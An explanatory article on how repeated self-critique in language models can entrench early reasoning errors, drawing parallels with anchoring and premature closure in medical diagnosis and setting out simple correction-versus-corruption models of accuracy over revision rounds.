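# How repeated self-critique entrenches early errors in AI reasoning

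## What a self-critique loop is, and what it shares with a doctor's diagnosis

A self-critique loop is a procedure in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question, criticises its own answer and then revises it, one or more times. Researchers also call this self-refinement. It appeals to developers because it could improve answers without retraining the model, and *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes current ways of training and running models as increasingly reliant on it. A loop sometimes repairs a mistake, but sometimes the mistake survives every review and ends up looking better supported than it did at the start. Similarly, in medicine, a wrong first diagnosis can survive months of follow-up by competent doctors, and much of the vocabulary for describing the problem in AI comes from research on diagnostic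 error.

### One loop, step by step

Suppose a model gets this question. Pens come in boxes of 12, a box costs £6, and the shop does not split boxes; what does Maria pay for 30 pens? She has to buy three boxes, so the answer is £18. The model passes over the clause about splitting and writes that one pen costs 50p, so 30 pens cost £15. This text is now the draft, meaning an earlier answer, with its reasoning, that the model can see while it revises. (The general name for the text a model writes while working towards an answer is a reasoning trace.)

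In the critique step, a prompt tells the model to look for mistakes in the draft. The model divides £6 by 12, multiplies by 30, gets £15 again and reports no errors. In the revision step, it tidies the wording and keeps £15. In the second round, the critique uses a different method, working out that 30 pens make 2.5 boxes and that 2.5 times £6 is also £15. A person might have wondered about the 2.5 boxes, but the critique is checking the arithmetic, which is correct. The loop's instructions say to stop once two critiques in a row have found nothing to fix, so it stops with Maria's total still at £15.

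Every check in that example was correct, but the error happened before the arithmetic began, and the model didn't reread the question in either review. If the same model were given the question in a new conversation, its answer might well account for the clause about boxes. A new attempt with no earlier draft in view is a clean restart, and it is the natural baseline for judging a loop.

### Why people expected loops to help

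People redraft, and redrafting usually helps. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, started from that observation. Their example is someone who types "Send me the data ASAP", notices how rude it sounds and rewrites it. Their procedure uses one model with three prompts, for answering, giving feedback and refining. If x is the question, y₀ the first answer and f₀ the feedback on it, then the model M produces each later answer as

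yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

for up to four rounds, or until the feedback signals that no more work is needed. Note what is inside the brackets. Every earlier draft stays in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues kept the history so that the model could learn from its past mistakes, but the same design keeps an early mistake in view for as long as the loop runs.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give a more theoretical argument for why a model should be able to find flaws in its own output, even though a model that understood the flaws could perhaps have avoided them. They argue that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, just as checking a solution to a computational problem can be easier than finding one. A sudoku that takes perhaps half an hour to fill in can be checked in a minute. The argument seems right for sudoku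 but is less obviously right for Maria's pens, where checking the answer properly means reading the question properly, which is what went wrong the first time.

The results of *Self-Refine* fit this worry fairly well. The loop improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. When the task was to write a reply in a conversation, GPT-4's refined version won 74.6% of comparisons and its single-pass version won 25.4%. School mathematics scores barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation, and found that the critique had misplaced the error in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. Only 6% came from a faulty revision after good feedback, so the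 critique was the main source of these failures. A conversational reply can nearly always be made more engaging, and asking for more detail rarely does harm, but correcting a wrong sum requires noticing the error.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the other well-known system of that year, gave the critic more information. One component attempted a task, a second scored the attempt, and a third wrote a short note on what had gone wrong. The system kept these notes, usually one to three, in a memory that the model could see on its next try. With this method, GPT-4 solved 91% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, up from 80%, and an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game.

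Much of that success came from the scoring. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the system was told after each try whether its answer was correct. On programming problems, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. Shinn and colleagues then took the tests away on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The full system had scored 68%, and a single attempt without reflection had scored 60%. Reflection without tests scored 52%, because the model could not identify when its code was already right and kept making harmful edits. Even with tests, the loop finished slightly below plain GPT-4 on a second set of Python problems, where 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

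### What information enters the loop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which the model receives no information beyond the question and its own output. Outside feedback is information the model did not produce in the loop, such as a test result, a proof checker's output or, in medicine, a new laboratory value. Tests the model writes for its own code are a borderline case. Their results count as outside feedback because running the code determines whether it passes, but that feedback is only about as good as the tests.

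Huang and colleagues also asked why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with. They pointed out that several earlier successes, *Reflexion* among them, had depended on using the known right answer to decide when to stop revising, which is best called oracle stopping. Real users can't do this because they don't have the right answer.

Oracle stopping makes a loop look better than it is because it leaves every right answer alone. The score after a round of revision depends on both the correction rate, the share of wrong answers it makes right, and the corruption rate, the share of right answers it makes wrong. Oracle stopping sets the corruption rate to zero, so revision can't lower the score. When Madaan and colleagues sent only the wrong answers to their mathematics problems back for refinement, GPT-3.5's score rose to 68.9%, compared with an unchanged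 64.1% without this filter.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no reliable evidence that a model prompted to criticise itself could correct its answers, except on some tasks unusually suited to self-correction. They did find good evidence that loops work where reliable outside feedback exists. The models in those studies are now long out of date, so the findings may not apply to present systems.

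### What counts as entrenchment

Entrenchment here means that seeing an early error in later rounds makes a model less likely to correct it than if it answered the question afresh. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong on its first try. It then gets 40 right when it starts over without the draft, but only 25 right when it revises with the draft in view. Revision leaves 75 errors, but only 15 of them count as entrenchment, because 60 would have remained even if the model had started over.

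Comparing revisions with restarts rules out the possibility that the model cannot solve the question, since restarts would then fail as often as revisions. To exclude such questions, Cheng and colleagues kept only those to which strong open models had given at least two right and at least two wrong answers. Models then answered either from scratch or with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. Accuracy was generally 10 to 20 points lower with wrong drafts, though the drop was smaller in the strongest models. Other models had often written the drafts, so the experiment resembles a self-critique loop closely but not exactly.

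Revision can also turn a right answer wrong. This lowers the score as entrenchment does, but the error appears during revision rather than in the first answer, and it counts toward the corruption rate. The two failures should be distinguished because the obvious remedy for one can worsen the other. A prompt that makes a model more willing to change its answers should help it correct entrenched errors, but it will also spoil more right answers. Both failures can also occur in sequence, when one round of revision introduces an error and later rounds preserve it.

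Other researchers have drawn the boundary elsewhere. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, wrote of "Degeneration-of-Thought", by which they meant that a model, once confident in an answer, produces no new ideas through further self-reflection even if the answer is wrong. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, offered a statistical definition that needs no answer key. A rational reasoner who expects to be more confident after thinking should be more confident already, so the change in a belief should average zero whatever the starting point:

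E[Δb | b = p] = 0

where b is the belief before reasoning and Δb is the change. He and colleagues fit a straight line predicting Δb from b, and the slope is their score. If forecasts that start at 70% end on average at 80%, and those that start at 30% end at 20%, the slope is 0.5 and the model is talking itself into whatever it already leaned towards. This is a useful measure for questions without a known answer, but it can part company with the definition above. A model that begins 99% sure of £15 and stays there has a slope of zero, however many restarts would have found £18.

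### A patient whose diagnosis hardened

Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, describes a 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain. A biopsy found signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and after consulting several specialties, the team provisionally diagnosed vasculitis of the brain. The man took steroids and another immune-suppressing drug, felt better and went home. Over the following months he still felt well, but repeated scans showed the masses progressing. Four months after his first visit, he returned confused and with badly impaired language, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

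Three terms from the study of diagnostic error apply to the patient's case. Anchoring means relying too heavily on a first impression when judging later information. The team took his recovery as confirmation of vasculitis, although steroids also relieve symptoms of brain tumours, and gave too little weight to the worsening scans. In a self-critique loop, anchoring happens during the critique, when the model checks its answer using the draft's reading of the question and so correctly calculates the price of 2.5 boxes.

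Premature closure means settling on an answer, and no longer considering others, before the evidence justifies it. Newman-Toker quotes the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." The counterpart in a self-critique loop is a stopping rule that ends the review when no errors are found, as if that meant no other answer fits. One proposed safeguard, forced alternatives, requires the reviewer to produce and weigh rival answers before keeping the current one.

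Diagnostic momentum occurs when people come to treat a tentative diagnosis as settled as it passes from one person or record to the next. The man's notes said "provisional" when he left hospital, but during follow-up clinicians gradually dropped that qualification, both in the notes and in their own thinking. Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* warns that electronic records make this worse, because a diagnosis first listed as probable gets copied into note after note. A self-critique loop that feeds its whole history into each new prompt copies its early answers forward in much the same way.

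In practice these errors occur together. The pilot study *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (2017) describes adjusting away from an anchor as a process that premature closure can cut short and a selective search for supporting evidence can distort. One patient's case is weak evidence, and Newman-Toker himself warns that hindsight biases such reviews, but controlled experiments such as *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (2026) also show related errors.

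### Where the comparison is weak

Some of the causes in doctors have no equivalent in models. The review *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* (2026) reports that premature closure often happens under time pressure or fatigue, and a doctor may also be reluctant to admit a mistake to colleagues. A model doesn't get tired by its tenth review and has no reputation to protect. When it behaves like an anchored doctor, the cause must be something else, so there is no reason to expect a model to benefit from remedies that work by giving people rest or letting them change their minds without embarrassment.

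A model can also answer a question again with no memory of its first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked it to choose again with its first answer either visible or hidden. It switched 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it could not. As they point out, nobody can run this experiment on people, because people remember what they said. A clean restart takes one more query for a model, while a hospital's nearest substitute is a new doctor who has not read the notes, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

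The model is worse off in another respect. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that human self-monitoring is at least partly separate from the processes that produce an answer, while a model's critique comes from the same parameters as its answer and has the same blind spots. Shared blind spots are a plausible explanation for Maria's pens, but they can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong drafts still lowered accuracy when the prompt said the draft was wrong, and a blind spot can't account for that because the model had already been told about the problem.

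The largest difference is whether new evidence arrives. The doctors of the man with the brain tumour received new scans during those months, each a reason to reconsider their diagnosis, and they erred by not adjusting to them. In intrinsic self-correction, the model receives no new evidence. The clause about unsplit boxes was there from the beginning, so the model is more like a doctor rereading yesterday's chart. A loop that runs tests, or that receives a patient's results one at a time, is much closer to clinical diagnosis.

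## Experiments on how doctors' first impressions persist

The idea of anchoring came to medicine from psychology. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an arbitrary starting number can pull people's later estimates towards it. The idea of premature closure developed within medicine, and by the mid-1980s researchers were inferring it from the problems that doctors had left off a patient's list. Croskerry (2002) catalogued thirty such mental shortcuts and biases for emergency physicians, with advice on countering each. Croskerry's 2003 paper, *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them*, became a standard source for the definitions, including that of diagnostic momentum.

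Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, reviewed 100 diagnostic errors to find out which kinds do the most damage. They found the cases through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. Seven errors were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the reviewers counted 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the errors and faulty organisation to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

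Every one of those cases had ended in an error, so the review can't show how often doctors settle on a diagnosis just as early and turn out to be right. The reviewers also knew the outcome of each case, and as *Diagnostic errors by medical students* points out, someone who knows that a diagnosis was wrong is more likely to find faults in the reasoning behind it. In the simulation study *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, two assessors watched 70 sessions in which newly qualified doctors treated a simulated emergency, and they saw premature closure in 78.6% of them. Yet the doctors reached the right diagnosis in 57 sessions, so at least 42 of those successes must have included premature closure. A reviewer who saw only the 13 failures would not have known this and could easily have blamed premature closure for all of them.

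### A misleading detail, early or late

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Awad Al Essa and colleagues avoided the problem of hindsight by adding misleading details to cases themselves. They asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates, who had not yet begun clinical training, to diagnose 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had three versions, with a misleading detail at the beginning, at the end or not at all. Each student saw every case once, with four cases in each version. In one case, the patient had cirrhosis of the liver but had also had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, so a student who answered "recurrent prostate cancer" had been misled by the earlier cancer.

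The computer showed the history, the physical examination and the laboratory results on separate screens and recorded the time spent on each. These times let the researchers compare two explanations of how a misleading detail causes diagnostic errors. If students settle on the diagnosis the detail suggests, they should spend less time on the rest of the case, whereas if the detail makes them weigh two diagnoses against each other, they should spend more.

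| Misleading detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Wrong answers matching the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

The detail lowered accuracy wherever it appeared, and the number of answers matching it more than doubled. Students read about 11% faster when the detail came early, but when it came late, their reading time did not differ significantly from reading without it. The study therefore supports hurrying, rather than competition, as the explanation, at least for early details.

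The evidence for an effect of position is weaker. Accuracy did not differ significantly between early and late details, and Al Essa and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two reading times. They told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and said that "the first impression is often correct", which they acknowledge may have made the effect larger. The students also struggled with cases that had nothing misleading in them, scoring only 0.27.

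Al Essa and colleagues regard premature closure as what happens once a doctor becomes confident in an early, wrong hypothesis, rather than as a bias. They write that "the biasing information is the culprit". They concede that the faster reading might equally come from confirmation bias, in which students keep reading mainly to verify what they already believe.

### Bias or ordinary updating

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary published with the experiment, admires the design but offers an explanation that Al Essa and colleagues had not considered. The detail is misleading only to the people who wrote the case. To the student it is one more finding about the patient, and changing one's mind in response to a finding is what a rational person should do. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes this precise. For two competing diagnoses A and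 B,

final odds of A against B = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

where each LR, or likelihood ratio, is how many times more common a finding is in A than in B, given the findings already counted. Suppose cirrhosis and recurrent cancer start at even odds. The old cancer operation favours recurrence by four to one, and the state of the liver favours cirrhosis by six to one. The odds end at six to four for cirrhosis, and without the operation they would have been six to one. So the detail makes the wrong diagnosis more likely without anyone having reasoned badly. Norman used an AI system to run a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case and got this pattern.

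Multiplication gives the same result in any order, though, so a perfect Bayesian would be equally misled by an early detail and a late one. An order effect is therefore much better evidence of anchoring than a fall in accuracy, but the experiment's evidence is weakest on order effects. The reading times are some evidence that position matters, but a sensible reader with a queue of patients might also skim after a strong early clue, so faster reading doesn't prove bias either.

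People do depart from Bayes' rule in other ways. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, gave 55 hospital doctors in training different versions of four cases. Some versions included extra findings that are typical of a disease but don't help distinguish it from the alternatives. Such findings have a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the odds of the disease, but they multiplied the odds that a doctor would diagnose it by 2.83. This is a clear mistake in weighing evidence, but it doesn't show that doctors treat the first piece of evidence differently from the rest.

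### A nurse's note in real emergency departments

Norman's objection suggests checking, outside the laboratory, whether doctors treat a first label as more informative than it is. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) had the data to do this, from 108,019 visits to the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. Before a doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and this note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

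After adjustment for known differences between the patients, doctors tested 8.8% of those with the heart failure note for a clot, compared with 13.4% of the others. When they did test, they took about 90 minutes to do so for patients with the note and 75 for the others. They also ordered the blood test for worsening heart failure more often for patients with the note. During the visit, they diagnosed clots in 0.08% of patients with the note and 0.23% of those without. Within 30 days, however, clots had been diagnosed in 1.2% and 1.1%, respectively.

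If the nurse's note had been good evidence against a clot, the patients who had it should have turned out to have fewer clots. They didn't, so the doctors seem to have given it too much weight. This is the most direct answer to Norman's objection in the research on real patients, but the numbers are small. Only about 4,400 visits had the heart failure note, and about 1% of those, fewer than 50, involved a clot. The results are compatible with a true clot rate about a fifth lower in those patients.

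The note was not assigned at random either. Patients with the note had been ill with heart failure for longer and had fewer risk factors for clots, and the nurse may have known things that were not in the database. A patient might also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart trouble had returned. Ly and colleagues say they can't exclude that possibility, and they think anchoring probably accounts for a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

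Two critics, Aberegg and Graham, pointed out that diagnoses differ from numbers. In their reply, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), Ly and Song agreed that earlier anchoring research had used numerical anchors and that controlled experiments with a diagnosis as the anchor would be useful. Researchers in Switzerland had already run a good experiment of this kind.

### A wrong diagnosis from the family doctor

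Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, had participants individually assess a mannequin simulating a heart attack. An experienced physician voiced the patient, who said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness and been told to go to hospital at once. Depending on the group, he said the family doctor had called it an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism. The physician followed the same script for every other answer in all groups.

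Of the 52 medical students who heard no diagnosis, 48 (92%) correctly identified the heart attack. Of the 52 who heard the wrong diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, only 14 (27%) did, and 31 repeated what they had heard. This second group had five minutes instead of four, to allow time for checking the family doctor's opinion. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it mentioned a heart attack even as a possibility. The wrong diagnosis had a smaller effect on qualified physicians, most of them several years out of medical school. Without a diagnosis, 20 of 21 were correct, compared with 15 of 23 who heard the wrong one.

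The students who heard no diagnosis are the human equivalent of a clean restart. The gap of 65 percentage points between them and the misled group is therefore very close to entrenchment as defined for self-critique loops, except that someone else made the original mistake. The physician figures are less certain because Meyer and colleagues stopped that part of the trial halfway, when the difference crossed a preset limit, and trials stopped early for this reason tend to exaggerate effects.

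A family doctor's opinion is evidence, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. But the misled students mostly failed to ask questions that would have given them better evidence. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to find the heart attack. Few people closely examined the family doctor's diagnosis of pulmonary embolism either, and the typical student asked only one question specific to it. The physicians acted on the diagnosis they had heard. Of the 23 who heard the wrong diagnosis, 12 measured a blood marker for clots, compared with 3 of the 18 who did not hear it. Those who heard it were also much less likely to give a standard heart drug. Routine practice gave some protection, since 21 of the 23 either named the heart attack or ordered the heart tracing that would probably have revealed it.

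### Why a written case can give a different answer

A similar experiment in the Netherlands found no loss of accuracy. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six referral letters, two with a correct diagnosis, two with a wrong one and two with none. Among the 39 interns analysed, accuracy was 0.57 with a correct diagnosis, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none, and the differences were not significant. The suggestions also didn't make the interns more confident or reduce the time they spent. But the interns listed fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one, averaging 1.52 with a correct suggestion and 1.42 with a wrong one, compared with 1.85 when there was none.

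Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperience protected the interns, because beginners reason more deliberately and notice conflicts more readily. That is hard to reconcile with the Swiss results, where students did much worse than physicians. A simpler explanation is that the interns received all the evidence in the letters, whatever they believed, while the Swiss participants had to decide what to ask. A wrong diagnosis does more harm if it also determines what information the doctor gathers. With so few interns and such large differences between cases, the result could also be due to chance. In one case, interns answered correctly 11 times out of 15 with the wrong suggestion, but only 4 times out of 13 with no suggestion.

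Doctors can still be misled by a wrong suggestion when the case is in writing, however. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues gave 38 hospital doctors in training 75 seconds to read each of eight cases and agree or disagree with a suggested diagnosis. The doctors accepted 80% of the correct suggestions. They also accepted 52% of the wrong ones according to the paper's text, though its average scores work out at about 41%. In a pilot without suggestions, 15 similar participants named the right diagnosis 82% of the time in the group of cases that later carried wrong suggestions. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis ought to be easier than naming the right one, so the wrong suggestions appear to have made the doctors less accurate. Time pressure may explain part of the difference from the Dutch interns, who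 took about two minutes per letter.

Van den Berge and colleagues expected the doctors to become more trusting after four correct suggestions in a row and more suspicious after four wrong ones, but neither happened. Four cases may be too few to build much trust, but the doctors' agreement didn't depend on the source having just proved reliable.

These findings don't show which mental process is at work. Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that a suggested diagnosis is very different from an arbitrary number because it gives the doctor a hypothesis to investigate. In their account, anchoring distorts how much weight doctors give the first information, and confirmation bias distorts their search for more. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask doctors what they suspected before the suggestion and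 then track which tests they requested. The Swiss trial recorded the tests but not the earlier suspicions.

Time spent reading or thinking doesn't reliably indicate either process. In the simulation study *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, confirmation bias was associated with prolonged evaluation of a narrow set of hypotheses. Someone can stop considering alternatives and still think hard about the hypothesis they favour, which is closer to what happened with Maria's pens.

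### The thin evidence on diagnostic momentum

The experiments with a family doctor's diagnosis test a single handover, but diagnostic momentum is supposed to build over a series of them. There is very little direct evidence that it does. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) reviews patients' moves from an emergency department to a ward, and describes how a provisional label such as "gastritis" could hide a heart attack once the ward team takes it as fact. The mechanism is plausible, but Kshatri made up the examples to illustrate it and cites no experiment in which clinicians became more certain of a diagnosis as it was passed on.

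Most of the other evidence is retrospective. *Three Cases of Biliary Disease Presenting With Chest Pain* includes a patient who arrived at hospital labelled as a suspected heart case and later returned through the same cardiac ambulance network. Cardiac tests were negative both times, but the heart label helped to delay recognition of the rising liver and bile enzymes that pointed to biliary disease. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* found that handovers contributed to 36 of 181 errors (20%) in malpractice claims. That figure covers every kind of handover failure, including lost information, and the reviewers knew how each lawsuit had ended. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found only three studies of anchoring in ambulance and helicopter medicine, two of them based on interviews or similar qualitative methods.

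A proper test would pass the same patient's notes through several doctors in turn, ask each one how certain the diagnosis was, and compare the last doctor with someone who had seen only the original findings. Researchers have not yet done this. There is strong evidence that one wrong label can mislead the next person, but the idea that four handovers are worse than one is still a reasonable guess.

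### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers also disagree about why some doctors recover from a wrong start and others don't. Croskerry's catalogue and Graber's case review encouraged the view that the main problem is biased thinking by doctors who know enough medicine. Martínez and Martínez agree, citing reviews in which premature closure and related biases cause more failures than gaps in knowledge. The malpractice claims suggest that gaps in knowledge matter more than this view allows. Reviewers of those claims found failures of judgement in 79% of errors and lack of knowledge in 48%. Both sets of reviewers worked backwards from known errors, and most errors had several causes, so the counts can't settle the disagreement.

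Al Essa and colleagues belong to a group that puts more weight on knowledge. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, studied the tendency to choose whatever comes easily to mind. The researchers showed 62 hospital doctors in training a set of cases with particular diseases, then asked them to diagnose new patients who resembled those cases but had something else. A biased diagnosis was one that named the disease they had just seen. The researchers then tested whether the doctors knew which findings distinguish these diseases from their lookalikes, allowing at most two seconds per answer. The better-informed doctors gave an average of 0.35 biased diagnoses out of a possible four, compared with 0.97 for the less-informed.

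Doctors who know more may differ in other ways, so a randomised trial is better evidence. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho and colleagues trained 91 Brazilian residents to compare similar diseases, with feedback, and tried to bias them a week later. Each resident studied either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, so the researchers could compare residents who had learned the relevant distinctions with those who hadn't. Al Essa and colleagues cite this work among their evidence that bias has no effect on doctors who know enough about the diseases. Norman is sympathetic, and notes little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise biases reduces their errors.

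The Swiss trial's questionnaire tested whether students knew the typical symptoms of a heart attack, whereas Mamede's experiments tested knowledge of what distinguishes one disease from another that resembles it. A student can know every typical symptom of a heart attack and still not know which question would rule out a clot in the lung. The trial therefore doesn't contradict Mamede's experiments, even though the students who recovered from hearing the wrong diagnosis knew no more than those who didn't. Nearly all the students could identify the heart attack when nobody had misled them, and those who had listed the quality and spread of the pain as typical symptoms were no more likely to ask about them.

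## Mathematical models of repeated revision

The Swiss trial could measure how much harm a wrong diagnosis did because a second group of students never heard it. Studies of self-critique loops often lack such a comparison. They report scores before and after revision, or over several rounds. Simple algebra shows that flat or falling scores have several possible causes, some unrelated to the model seeing its own drafts, so these scores alone don't show that the loop has entrenched the model's early errors.

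### Gains and losses in one round

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises every answer once. Let p be its accuracy before revising, c the correction rate and g the corruption rate. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, and revision makes a share c of them right, which adds (1 − p)c to the accuracy. Right answers make up p of the total, and revision spoils a share g of them, which takes away pg. So

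change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pg

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then revises its answers, with a probability c = 0.20 of correcting each wrong answer and g = 0.05 of spoiling each right one. If it starts with 70 right answers, revision corrects 6 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 3.5 of the right ones on average, so the expected score rises to 72.5. If it starts with 90 right answers, revision corrects 2 and spoils 4.5 on average, so the expected score falls to 87.5. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the model that starts at 90 has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

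*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits self-correction into two abilities, keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, and shows that accuracy after revision is a weighted sum of the two. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this equation is an accounting identity rather than a theory. It holds exactly for any set of answers scored by the same rule before and after revision, whatever the model or prompt. Researchers now use this accounting fairly routinely. For instance, *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tracks "recovery" and "regression" at each round.

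Revision raises accuracy only if the gains exceed the losses, which means

c > g × p/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) grows very quickly as accuracy approaches 100%.

| Accuracy before revision | p/(1 − p) | Correction rate needed to break even if g = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 75% | 3 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible |

Revision raises accuracy only while c/g is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the model's current accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and g is the share of right answers it spoils. At 95% accuracy, a model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 can't gain from revision even if it corrects every error. Reitich, Liu and Meng derived the same condition independently in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026). They treat the loop as a control system, like a thermostat and a room, except that one model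 is both the controller and the thing it controls. They advise iterating only while the condition holds.

To apply that advice, a developer has to know c and g separately, and can't work them out from before-and-after scores alone. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. The drop shows only that GPT-4 spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. It might have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, so the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. With oracle stopping, which leaves right answers alone, GPT-4's score rose to 195, so it must have repaired exactly four errors. Without an oracle, a developer can find the two rates only by recording what happened to each answer.

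The two rates can vary even for the same model, depending on the questions, the prompt and whatever else is in its context. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given material that another model had written to help.

### Accuracy over many rounds

Suppose now that c and g stay the same from round to round. Each round turns an accuracy of p into

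c + (1 − c − g)p

and the accuracy stops moving when this equals p, which happens at

long-run accuracy = c/(c + g)

Suppose each round of revision corrects a wrong answer with probability c and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability g. Accuracy then approaches c/(c + g), and each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − c − g. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and tests it. With c = 0.20 and g = 0.05, the long-run accuracy is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

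| Round | Starting at 70% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 84.2% |
| Long run | 80% | 80% |

Both columns describe the same loop, but a reader might recommend it to everybody after seeing only the middle one, or conclude that it was ruining the model's answers after seeing only the right-hand one.

Long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio of the correction rate to the corruption rate. A prompt that doubles both rates leads to the same accuracy in fewer rounds. A prompt improves long-run accuracy only if it raises the correction rate by a larger factor than the corruption rate. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that prompts that made models better at correcting wrong answers usually made them worse at keeping right ones, and vice versa.

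Individual answers can keep changing after the score levels off. At 80%, the loop in the table still corrects four of every hundred answers each round and makes four others wrong.

With oracle stopping, g is zero, so long-run accuracy is c/c, or 100%, no matter how poor the reviewer is, as long as it occasionally finds a right answer. Starting from 70% with c = 0.20, accuracy would reach about 85% after three rounds and 97% after ten.

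The same equations also describe how individual errors change over repeated revision. In the example, an answer that began wrong has a 46% chance of being right after three rounds, compared with 88% for one that began right. After many rounds, both have an 80% chance. When the rates are constant, the starting answer matters less with each round, which is the opposite of the persistence of early errors that people fear.

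Yang and colleagues found real revision loops that behave this way. They estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict the next several. The predicted curves were close to the results of five actual rounds in several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of first answers that were from 0% to 100% correct, and its accuracy reached the same level each time. When they asked the model "Are you sure?", its score on school mathematics fell towards a limit below its starting point, as in the right-hand column of the table.

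Unlike *Self-Refine*, their procedure fed only the latest answer back to the model and repeated the question. If an error became harder to fix the longer it stayed in the prompt, c would shrink over the rounds and accuracy would settle below the predicted limit. The constant-rate model is most useful for describing loops in which errors don't become harder to fix in this way.

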